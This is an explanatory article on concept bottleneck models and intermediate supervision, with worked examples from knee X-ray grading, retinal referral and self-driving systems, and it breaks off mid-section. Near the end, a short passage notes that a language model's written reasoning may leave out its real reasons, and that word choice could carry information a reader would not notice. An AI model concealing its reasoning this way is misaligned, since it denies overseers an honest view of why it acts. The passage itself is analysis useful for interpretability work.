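# Concept bottlenecks and intermediate supervision in end-to-end neural networks

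## Modular pipelines, end-to-end networks and the space between

Engineers train most neural networks end to end, which means they supply inputs and correct final answers and leave the steps in between to the training procedure. Intermediate supervision adds a training signal for some of those steps, using properties that people can name. For instance, a network that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray might also have to predict whether the image shows a bone spur. In a concept bottleneck model, the grade depends only on such predictions. In this field, a "concept" is a human-named property of an input for which people have labels or could make them, such as "bone spur" or "wing is black".

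### Training a network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The X-ray enters as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer produces a single number, the predicted grade.

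Training starts from weights that are more or less random, so the early predictions are bad, and a loss function measures how bad. If radiologists graded a knee 3 and the network's output is 1.4, the squared-error loss is (3 − 1.4)² = 2.56. Calculus gives the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight w, and the training program moves every weight a small step downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

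Here η sets the size of the step. After many such steps over thousands of graded X-rays, the predictions come close to the radiologists' grades.

The loss depends only on the final grade. If we double the weights going into one inner unit and halve the weights coming out of it, then with the fixed function above, the unit's value doubles but the grade stays the same for every possible X-ray. Two networks can also reach the same loss through quite different internal computations. So a value of 0.7 at some inner unit reflects whatever helped with the grade, and no term in end-to-end training ties it to bone spurs in particular.

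Units may come to mean something even if training doesn't require it, and recent evidence from language models points the same way. Many researchers have held that single units respond to unrelated things because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, an idea known as superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of units in one open language model have one main role when their positive and negative values are considered separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most units in a related model had a single dominant role, though some were mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined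 what units add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Even a unit with one clear function does not help a radiologist much, because training determines that function and it may not match anything in her textbook. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network on knee grades alone, then fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's inner values, to predict ten findings that radiologists use. The probe's average error was 0.68, on a scale where guessing the average every time would score about 1. Networks trained on the findings had an error of 0.53. So the ordinary network held part of what a radiologist would look for, but imprecisely. Even a good probe would not establish that the grade depends on a finding, because the network may not use everything that can be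 read off its inner values.

### Modular pipelines

The older way to get intermediate values with known meanings is to build the system in pieces. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) describe a car that has to keep its lane on a highway and match its speed to the traffic. In the modular version, one part detects vehicles from the camera, another detects them from radar, and a third merges the two results. Other parts find the lanes and choose a policy, such as following the car in front, and a last one turns the policy into steering and acceleration. The end-to-end version is a single network that computes steering and acceleration directly from video and radar. Real pipelines can be much longer than this example. Stanley, which won a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, ran on about thirty modules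 in six layers.

Modules that learn from data need labels of their own, such as boxes around vehicles or tracings of lane markings. An end-to-end network needs none of these labels because a recording of a person driving already pairs the camera's view with what the driver did. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, acknowledge this advantage but prove that in some situations an end-to-end system needs exponentially more examples overall than a modular one.

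The labelling effort gives engineers intermediate outputs to inspect when the car misbehaves. If it brakes for no reason, they can check whether the camera module detected a vehicle that was not there. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, call this a major advantage of pipelines and say that errors are much harder to trace in an end-to-end system because it lacks intermediate outputs. But the advantage is limited to what passes between modules, because a modern vehicle detector is usually a neural network itself, and its internals are no easier to interpret than any other network's.

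The same hand-offs let errors pass from one module to the next. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a misread traffic light, which leads the planning module to choose a path that ends in a collision. Speech translation has the same problem when one module transcribes a sentence and another translates the transcript. As *Listening or Reading?* (2025) points out, the translator cannot correct the transcriber's errors, because it receives only the text. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), training the whole system together counteracts this compounding of errors but reduces interpretability, which makes debugging and safety guarantees harder.

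Interfaces also discard information, even when every module works correctly. A transcript drops emphasis and pauses, which sometimes settle what a sentence means. A driving pipeline commonly reduces each moving object to a three-dimensional box, and later modules cannot recover what the box leaves out, which often includes how uncertain the detection was. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a driver at night who infers a hidden car from its headlights reflecting off other objects. A planner that receives only a list of object locations cannot make that inference, whereas an end-to-end network can in principle learn it from the pixels. Adding a "reflection" field to the interface would fix this case, but designers would have to anticipate many other rare cases and how each depends on context. For example, a car should slow down when a ball rolls into a residential street because a child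 may follow, but on a highway, braking hard for the same ball may be the greater danger.

Which design is more accurate depends on the task and the year. In speech translation, *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025) still found a pipeline more accurate from English to German and called pipelines the state of the art. By June 2026, *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) reported a slightly higher score for an end-to-end model translating into English, with 0.880 on an automatic quality metric against 0.861 and 0.852 for two pipelines. The models were also trained differently, so the gap cannot be attributed to architecture alone.

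### Between the two

Much current work falls between modular pipelines and end-to-end networks. Part of the confusion comes from the term "end-to-end". In *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the newsletter Understanding AI quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who noted that the term describes a training strategy, not an architecture. Error signals run back through the whole system, which may still have distinct parts. In the stricter sense that matters for concept bottlenecks, an end-to-end network also has no labels for the intermediate steps.

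Waymo's robotaxis occupy the middle ground. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that pass each other learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose format is learned in training. The system also outputs objects, semantic attributes and elements of a road map, which the company uses to check the car's behaviour as it drives. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that the task of driving "is not one where you can just enumerate a set ..." that would suffice. The embeddings can carry information that the named outputs leave out.

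Knee X-rays are a clearer case because radiologists largely agree on which variables matter. They grade osteoarthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale by looking for particular findings. Koh and colleagues used data from 4,172 patients, with 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. Their ten concepts are five findings on each side of the joint: narrowing of the space between the bones, and bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) on the thigh bone and the shin bone.

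A modular team would build a detector for each finding and a separate rule that turns findings into a grade. Intermediate supervision keeps a single network and trains ten of its inner values to match the radiologists' findings. If it uses only an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty during training for getting the findings wrong, the grade may still draw on anything else in the picture. A concept bottleneck computes the grade from the ten values alone. It therefore largely shares the pipeline's strengths and weaknesses: somebody has to label the findings, a doctor can inspect them, a wrong finding can make the grade wrong, and the grade cannot use anything the ten values fail to capture. An auxiliary loss needs the same labels and does not limit the information available for the grade, but it gives a doctor no assurance that the grade rests on the findings she reads.

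Even here, the labels are less reliable than they seem. The researchers dropped eight of the original eighteen findings, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training data. Most of the remaining findings come from one reader's judgement. Nobody had assessed spurs and sclerosis in patients who never reached grade 2 in either knee, so the researchers entered zeros. That made most grade 0 knees indistinguishable from grade 1 knees by their findings, so the researchers merged the two grades.

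The problem is harder in driving. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company gave up its modular system, which was easier to debug, partly because "codifying human values was really difficult". An end-to-end network encodes the trade-off between a passenger's comfort and a stranger's safety in unlabelled weights. If engineers can make a network show the bone spur behind a grade, could the same method show people which factors affect a system's actions, and how much?

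### Attributes before 2020

The idea of predicting nameable properties first predates today's neural networks. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) wanted to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of many describable aspects of a face, such as gender or age, and used the outputs as a compact description of the face. Labelling was already a burden, and their second method avoided it by measuring how closely a face, or a region of one, resembles those of particular reference people.

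In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used attributes to recognise kinds of animal without any training pictures of them, which an ordinary classifier could not do. A program that has learned "striped" and "hooved" from other animals can recognise a zebra in the first picture of one it is given, provided it has a table of which animals have which attributes. Lampert and colleagues took their table from earlier research on how strongly people associate 85 attributes with different animals.

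End-to-end networks soon became more accurate than these systems, which led to a belief that one must choose between accuracy and human-readable steps. According to Koh and colleagues, attribute methods remained in use mainly where examples were scarce. Around 2018, deep networks with a layer of named variables began to reappear for particular tasks, such as diagnosing retinal disease. Koh and colleagues' 2020 paper gave the approach its present name and a general method, which resizes one layer of any end-to-end network to have one unit per concept and adds a loss that pulls each unit towards its label. On the knee data, the resulting models did at least as well as the ordinary network, which cast doubt on the need to choose.

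Concept labels were still expensive. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, credit the next step to models such as CLIP, which represent images and text in the same numerical space. A photograph's closeness to the phrase "black wing" in that space serves as its score for that concept, so nobody has to annotate the photograph. However, these scores match the concepts they are named after less reliably than human labels do.

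### Soft values, hard values and mutual information

A concept unit can pass on its prediction as a soft value, which is a real number such as 0.83, or as a hard value, which is that number rounded to 0 or 1. The choice affects how much information the rest of the network gets from the unit. In two of the three kinds of bird classifier that Koh and colleagues built, the final stage received real-valued scores even though the concept labels were yes or no.

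Mutual information puts a number on the difference. For two variables A and B, it measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The value is measured in bits. It is zero when A and B are independent, and one when each determines the answer to the same question with two equally likely answers.

In an invented set of 100 knees, half have severe arthritis, and a "bone spur" unit outputs one of four soft values for each knee.

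| Soft value | Hard value | Knees | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

With hard values, 40 of the 50 knees marked 1 are severe, and so are 10 of the 50 marked 0. The four combinations have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the formula gives 2 × 0.4 × log₂(1.6) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.4), or about 0.28 bits. The same calculation on the soft values gives about 0.51 bits, so rounding removes nearly half of the information about severity in the unit's output.

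The formula does not show where the extra 0.23 bits come from. Larger spurs may get higher scores, or the score may also reflect the narrowed joint space in the same picture. Either way, the "bone spur" score contains information that a yes-or-no spur label does not, which researchers call information leakage.

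## Concept bottlenecks and auxiliary losses

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions, and the second receives nothing except the output of the first. The concept encoder g turns an input x, such as the pixels of a knee X-ray, into k numbers, one per concept. The label predictor f turns those k numbers into the final output:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

A hat marks a prediction, so c₁ is a radiologist's score for the first finding and ĉ₁ is the network's. Because f receives only the ten predicted findings from g, two X-rays with the same predictions always receive the same grade, even if they differ in other ways. In Koh and colleagues' knee model, g is a standard 18-layer image network and f is a small three-layer network. Their bird model uses a simpler f, which computes a weighted sum of 112 attribute scores for each of 200 species.

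### Three ways to train the two halves

Each training example consists of an input x, its concept labels c and the correct output y. L_Y is the loss on the final output, and L_C is the loss on one concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses.

Independent training fits the two halves separately:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

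Here i runs over the training examples, j runs over the concepts, and "arg min" means the function with the lowest total loss. The label predictor f learns to turn a radiologist's findings into a grade. In use, f instead receives the encoder's findings, which contain errors that were absent from its training data.

Sequential training deals with that mismatch. It fits g in the same way, runs it over the training images, and then fits f to the predictions:

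$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

If the encoder predicts sclerosis unreliably, f can learn to give that finding less weight. The encoder still learns only from the concept labels.

Joint training fits both halves at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

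In joint training, the gradient of the task loss flows back through f into g, so training can move a concept unit away from its label wherever that improves the grade prediction. The weight λ determines how heavily the loss penalizes this deviation. As λ approaches 0, the concept labels lose their influence and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network with a narrow layer. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

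A small example shows the trade. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no concepts with true values (1, 0), that it predicts (0.8, 0.3), and that its task loss on this example is 0.5. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is cross-entropy, which Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, write for each concept as

$$L_C = -c \ln \hat c - (1-c)\ln(1-\hat c)$$

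The first concept contributes −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223 and the second −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.357, for a total of 0.580. With λ = 1, the joint loss is 0.5 + 0.580 = 1.080, and more than half of it comes from the concepts. With λ = 0.01, the joint loss is 0.5 + 0.0058 ≈ 0.506, and roughly 1% comes from the concepts.

Now suppose that some change in the weights would lower the task loss to 0.4 but blur the concept predictions to (0.6, 0.5).

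| Concept predictions | Task loss | Concept loss | Joint loss, λ = 1 | Joint loss, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.580 | 1.080 | 0.506 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.4 | 1.204 | 1.604 | 0.412 |

The change improves the final answer but makes the concept units worse. It raises the joint loss when λ = 1, so training doesn't make it, but it lowers the joint loss when λ = 0.01, so training does.

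Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds, in each case the value that gave the most accurate final output while the concept predictions stayed good. The two settings are closer than they look because the formula sums the concept losses. The ten knee findings at weight 1 add ten times their average loss, while the 112 bird attributes at weight 0.01 add about 1.1 times theirs. When they tried 0.01 on the knees, the concept units matched their labels so poorly that replacing the predicted findings with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

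### Editing a concept

In an intervention, a person changes a predicted concept value and the output is recomputed. In the knee model, a radiologist who disagrees with the prediction about a bone spur overwrites that one number, and f uses the new value to compute the output again.

Editing a concept in the sequential and joint bird models takes an extra step because f receives logits, which can be any real number. σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) turns a logit ℓ into a probability, and no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1, so a person who knows that the wing is black has no obvious number to enter. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that unit's training values for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". They called the procedure ad hoc and suspected that it partly explained why edits helped these models less than the independent one.

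The edit changes the network's value, not the knee itself. If swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it, correcting a wrong "swelling" value can still improve the predicted grade, even though reducing the patient's swelling would not change the arthritis.

### Auxiliary losses

With an auxiliary loss, the concepts and the final output branch off from the same shared layers. If h(x) stands for the output of those layers, then

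$$\hat c = q(h(x)), \qquad \hat y = s(h(x))$$

where q and s are the two branches. Training minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept losses, which is the same sum as in joint training. Only the wiring differs. Researchers draw this structure as c ← x → y, whereas a bottleneck is x → c → y.

The formula for ŷ does not include ĉ, so a radiologist who changes "bone spur" from 0.9 to 0 gets the same grade. The spur labels affect the grade only through training, where their loss changes the weights in the shared layers. Koh and colleagues trained such networks as a comparison and found their accuracy similar to that of the other models, but set them aside because nobody could intervene on them.

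Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou combine the two structures. Their network has a bottleneck, but during training the layers that feed the concepts also feed a second branch, which predicts the label directly. This branch adds a training signal about the task. The final output comes from the concepts alone, so editing the concepts can still change it.

Another way to get edits is to leave an ordinary network's wiring alone and change its inner values. Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a finished network and a smaller set of images with concept labels. They first train a probe q on the values z at some inner layer. When a doctor supplies corrected findings c′, a search looks for new inner values z′ that satisfy the probe and stay close to the old ones:

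$$\arg\min_{z'} \;\alpha\, L_C\big(q(z'),\, c'\big) + d(z, z')$$

Here d is a distance, and α sets how much weight agreement with the doctor gets relative to staying close. The later layers then compute a new output from z′. Koh and colleagues had objected that even if a combination of units predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the network's values for that concept alone. The search produces a specific change, and it can hold the other labelled findings steady. It can't guarantee this for unlabelled properties, which may depend on the same inner values and change with them. Marcinkevičs and colleagues also found that edits worked better after they trained the network further for that purpose.

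### Side channels

A side channel adds a direct route from input to output to a model that also uses its concepts:

$$\hat y = f\big(g(x),\, r(x)\big)$$

Designers add the residual r(x), a set of unlabeled numbers, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything that helps with the task. With this design, editing ĉ changes the output, which it doesn't with an auxiliary loss, but the change may be the wrong size.

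To see why, suppose a severity score should be 2 for knees with a spur and 0 for knees without one. The label predictor computes ŷ = aĉ + br, where ĉ is the predicted spur concept and r is the residual. Suppose also that, on the training data, ĉ and r both equal 1 when there is a spur and 0 when there isn't. Every pair of weights with a + b = 2 then fits the training data perfectly, so the task loss does not distinguish between them. But the pairs respond differently when a doctor corrects a mistaken spur by changing ĉ from 1 to 0. If a = 2 and b = 0, the score correctly falls from 2 to 0. If a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, it falls only to 1.5, because r is still 1.

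Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) devised tests for this duplication in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. One of their datasets has 100 kinds of object in 20 groups of five, and the groups serve as the concepts. Knowing only the group gives a one-in-five chance of identifying the object, so the residual should ideally encode only which of the five it is. One test replaces an image's concepts with those of another image chosen at random. If the network still identifies the object correctly, the residual must also contain the group. Another test scrambles the residual, which should reduce accuracy only a little when the concepts are sufficient for the task, and much more when they are not.

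The same researchers tried three ways to keep concept information out of the residual. Two of them reduce the correlation between the concepts and the residual, which measures only linear dependence. In the example above, r and ĉ would be perfectly correlated, so either method could reduce that correlation, but a residual can also encode a concept nonlinearly. The third method therefore reduces an estimate of the mutual information between them. Koh and colleagues had already suggested an adversarial loss for this purpose. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to recover the concepts from the side channel, and the main network is penalized when the second succeeds. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model, CB-LLM, that uses adversarial training in this way.

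However, removing duplicates does not limit how much a model relies on its residual. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure this reliance by computing each prediction twice, once normally and once with the side channel's content replaced by something independent of the input. Their score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree, so a score of 60% means the side channel changes the answer for 40% of inputs. Models they trained for accuracy alone relied heavily on the side channel, even on a task for which the concepts were sufficient.

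The label predictor can be part of the cause. Suppose a diagnosis holds when exactly one of two findings is present. The two findings determine the diagnosis, but no weighted sum of them can separate the positive cases from the negative ones. If f is a weighted sum, which people like because they can read off the weights, training can make the side channel carry "first finding without the second" and "second without the first", which lets the sum separate the cases. A designer who insists on a readable final step may therefore push the model towards unreadable inputs. So a low score on Debot and Marra's measure doesn't prove that a concept was missing from the list.

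### What the main variants let through

Most later designs relax the bottleneck in some way, so it helps to check, for each one, which values reach the label predictor and which of those values an edit changes.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replace each concept's single number with a vector of m numbers. For every concept the network computes two vectors from the input, ĉ⁺ for "present" and ĉ⁻ for "absent", and a probability p̂ that the concept is present. What passes on is the mixture

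$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\,\hat c_i^{+} + (1 - \hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^{-}$$

With ten findings and a vector of 16 numbers for each, the label predictor receives 160 numbers instead of ten. If the model gives a spur a probability of 0.1 and a doctor changes it to 1, the vector sent to the label predictor changes from mostly ĉ⁻ to only ĉ⁺. During training, the researchers set a random quarter of the concepts, on average, to their true values so that the label predictor would respond well to later edits.

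The edit selects one of the two vectors but doesn't change its contents. Both vectors are computed from the X-ray, so two knees with "spur present" can pass on quite different numbers, which may reflect the size of the spur or something unrelated to spurs. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes concept embeddings as a larger bottleneck, while Debot and Marra count the vectors as a side channel. The second description seems better, since the loss ties only the probability to a label. But unlike the information in an ordinary residual, the extra information in an embedding belongs to a particular concept, and some of it changes when a person edits that concept.

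Post-hoc bottlenecks start from a finished network and leave its weights frozen. To add a concept such as "stripes", Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, take 50 pairs of images with and without stripes and find the flat boundary that best separates them in the network's inner space. The direction v at right angles to that boundary represents the concept. An image with inner values h(x) then gets the score

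$$\hat c_i = \frac{h(x)\cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

and a weighted sum of the scores, with many weights at or near zero, gives the output. The example images can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to label the concepts in the training data. For skin lesions, eight concepts from a separate collection were enough to build a model, among them the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists associate with melanoma. Only the concept scores pass through, as real numbers. But the frozen network's training never included a concept loss, so a score can be only as good as what the network already represents.

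Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a hybrid version for when the concepts are insufficient. They fix the concept part and then train a residual on the network's full activations, giving the output f(ĉ) + r(h(x)). Dropping r restores the plain bottleneck. Because the two parts are added, editing one concept always shifts the output by that concept's weight times the change. However, the residual may still contain the concept's old value. The concept scores and the residual are both linear functions of the same activations, so r can reproduce or cancel any concept's contribution. In the researchers' tests, r changed the output mainly where the concept part was wrong, but they acknowledged that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

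The design by Marcou and colleagues tries to make the residual follow an edit. It treats the concept scores and the residual scores as jointly normal (bell-curve) variables and learns how they vary together. With one concept and one residual number, correcting the concept moves the residual's expected value by

$$\Delta r = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(c, r)}{\operatorname{Var}(c)}\,\Delta c$$

If the covariance is 0.6, the variance is 1 and the doctor's correction lowers the spur score by 3, the residual falls by 1.8. A further loss penalises wrong final answers after such corrections. The method can help most when the residual and the concepts overlap somewhat, because an edit doesn't change the residual at zero covariance, and the residual adds little information beyond the concepts at very high covariance. Even when the method works as intended, the correction changes unnamed values in the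 residual, and the doctor can't check whether they changed for the right reason.

### A tissue map of the retina

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that recommends how urgently a patient with eye trouble needs a specialist. A first network assigns each point in a three-dimensional scan of the retina one of 15 labels, which cover normal anatomy, signs of disease and flaws in the image. A second network receives only the resulting map of labels and outputs one of four levels of urgency, along with probable diagnoses.

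People labelled about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans, and the researchers trained the first network on these scans. They then ran it on 14,884 scans and trained the second network on the resulting maps. This is sequential training of a bottleneck, because the second network receives only these maps, not the raw scan, and people can name every value in them.

The case is hard because of the map's size. Fifteen possible labels at just 1,000 points can carry up to about 3,900 bits, compared with 10 bits for ten yes-or-no findings. The map can therefore convey details that have no label of their own, such as the thickness of a layer or the outline of a pocket of fluid. A clinician can check whether the map shows fluid in the right place, and could in principle edit it. But another deep network turns the map into a referral, so she would not learn from the map alone why this pattern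 of fluid makes a case urgent.

The map removes the look of a particular scanner. When the researchers fed in scans from another manufacturer's device, 46.6% of referrals were wrong. They then retrained the first network with 152 labelled scans from the new device added and left the second unchanged, and the error fell to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients). On the original device the error was 5.5%, the same as for an end-to-end network trained for comparison. So on this task a bottleneck of named values did not measurably reduce accuracy, probably because the map can hold so much information.

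De Fauw and colleagues point out that one label per point may not be enough for other diseases, and suggest adding channels for continuous features such as inflammation. The system would still be a bottleneck if people labelled those features, but without labels the extra channels would be a side channel.

### Driving networks

Driving systems can contain several of these structures at once. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023) introduced UniAD, which trains detection, tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy prediction (which patches of road other traffic will fill in the next few seconds) and planning in one network. Its designers judged that going directly from sensors to a planned path, with no supervision in between, was inadequate for safety and interpretability. They then asked which intermediate tasks planning needs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*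 (2026), a survey, calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because it trained perception and prediction to serve the plan.

The designers answered their question with ablations, retraining the network with some tasks left out. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, a set of talk slides from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that tracking and mapping improve motion forecasting, and that forecasting and occupancy prediction are linked. The designers first trained perception alone, then froze the layers that build a view of the scene from above and trained everything after them together.

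According to the supplement to *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, the planner takes in a learned vector representing the car itself and the full grid of bird's-eye-view features. It doesn't take in a list of named objects, so the system is not the bottleneck it resembles in a diagram, where planning comes at the end of a row of named tasks. If an engineer deletes a pedestrian from the displayed detections, the planned path need not change, since the pedestrian is still represented in the grid. Marking an area as occupied can change the path, because a later step moves the planner's proposed path away from areas that the network predicts other traffic will fill. Detection therefore works much like an auxiliary loss, while occupancy directly affects the output, although the grid provides a large side channel around it.

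It is harder to establish whether the intermediate labels made UniAD plan better. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presented a network without UniAD's costly modules or manual 3D labels, and reported a collision rate of 0.43% at three seconds against UniAD's 0.71%. Both figures come from open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with a recording without having the car drive it. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), a small network that received only the car's own motion, with no camera input, matched the best systems on such tests. This weakens the comparison as evidence either for or against the labels. *UniTeD* (2026) gives some support for joint training, since training perception and planning together gained 2.8 points on a driving score over keeping them separate. However,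 both versions had perception, and the experiment varied how the parts were connected and trained.

Waymo's systems show the same mixture. Understanding AI quotes the company's paper on EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini that maps camera data directly to planned paths, objects and elements of the road map. As described, this is the auxiliary structure, since the objects and the path are parallel outputs. Waymo's current design looks closer to a side channel. A diagram from *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) has the label "Objects, sensor embeddings" between the network that merges the sensors and the one that produces driving actions. If the objects and embeddings both pass from the first network to the second, as the diagram suggests, deleting an object could affect the car's behaviour, but traces of that object would remain in the embeddings.

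Waymo presents the structured outputs as an advantage over both pure end-to-end and modular designs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky because even the best models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, which also does not establish how far the car's actions depend on the named objects. Establishing that would require a test like Debot and Marra's, with the embeddings blanked out.

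### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out readable reasoning before they answer. Gao and colleagues call a readable component intrinsic to a model if it lies on the critical computation path, so that modifying it directly alters the output. Written reasoning can meet this definition because each piece of text a language model produces depends on the text before it. If someone changes a number halfway through the reasoning and lets the model continue, the answer may well change.

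But a bottleneck has to be the only path to the answer, and a model that writes out its working can still draw on the question directly, because the question remains part of its input. The model also does a large internal calculation to produce each word, and very little of it appears in the text. It may therefore reach an answer for reasons that its working leaves out, or produce working that has little effect on the answer. If the question is x, the working is c and the answer is y, this is the structure with a side channel, and it has the same difficulty with edits. Correcting a step in the working may leave the answer unchanged because the model has another route to it.

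The working also gets its meaning differently from a list of concepts. A radiologist's label ties the "bone spur" unit to spurs. Developers can score each step of the working during training, which would be intermediate supervision. If they score only the final answer, no loss ties the sentences to the computation they appear to describe. Developers could close the side channel by giving the working to a second model without the question, but the choice and order of words could still carry information that no reader would notice. The decimals of a soft concept value can also carry hidden information, but a page of text has room for far more.

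## When intermediate labels make a task easier to learn

Collecting ten findings per X-ray costs more than collecting one grade. Theorists measure the benefit of such labels by their effect on sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error. Under the standard definition, the trained system may fail on at most a fraction ε of new inputs, and the learner must achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ, because an unlucky set of examples can mislead any method. If ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of training sets of the required size must produce a system with an error rate of 1% or less.

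The number of examples a learner needs depends on how rich a family of rules it chooses from. If some rule in the family makes no errors, about D/ε examples are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. D is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If D = 50, there are 50 inputs for which every pattern of yes-or-no answers fits some rule, so the learner can't infer anything about the last answer from the other 49.

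Intermediate labels can reduce the number of examples needed to learn a task. They can also make it faster to find the right rule among those that fit the examples.

### Checking a car that almost never fails

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proved an exponential gap between end-to-end and modular driving systems in the number of examples needed to check a system, not to train it. In their setup, a tester must distinguish a car that fails at most a fraction ε of the time from one that fails 2ε of the time. The worse car fails about once in 1/(2ε) examples, so with far fewer examples the tester will probably see no failures from either car. An end-to-end system therefore needs on the order of 1/ε examples for the check alone.

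Now suppose an accident requires several things to go wrong at once, for instance that the camera misses a vehicle, the radar misses it too, and the vehicle is dangerously close. Call these events z₁ to z_T, and suppose that each is at most c times likelier when the earlier ones have happened. Then

$$P(z_1 \wedge \dots \wedge z_T) \le c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

With three events of probability 10⁻⁶ each and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, a tester who sees none of the three events in 16 million examples can be 95% confident that each has a probability below about 10⁻⁶. Those 16 million examples therefore support a bound that would take around 10¹⁸ examples to establish for an end-to-end system.

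The argument depends heavily on c. Suppose the radar misses half of the vehicles that the camera misses, perhaps because an overturned truck confuses both. Then c is 500,000 for this pair, and they fail together at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻¹². Testing each detector separately would not reveal the problem, and testing directly for joint failures at a rate of 10⁻¹² would take about 10¹² examples, a number the decomposition was supposed to avoid. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support one of their assumptions, that a detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than elsewhere, by noting that such vehicles are close and that unusual ones are more often at the side of the road. They also assume that the car almost never fails when every module works. Their example of such a failure is a tyre explosion, but the category also includes every hazard for which nobody thought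 to build a module.

A concept bottleneck doesn't automatically get this advantage. The probabilities multiply because several safeguards have to fail together. In the knee model, a single wrong finding can make the grade wrong, so errors in different findings tend to add up.

### Finding a hidden rule

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) has a stronger result for training. In its main example, the learner is given a string of bits and must determine whether the number of 1s in a particular half of the positions is odd or even, without knowing which half.

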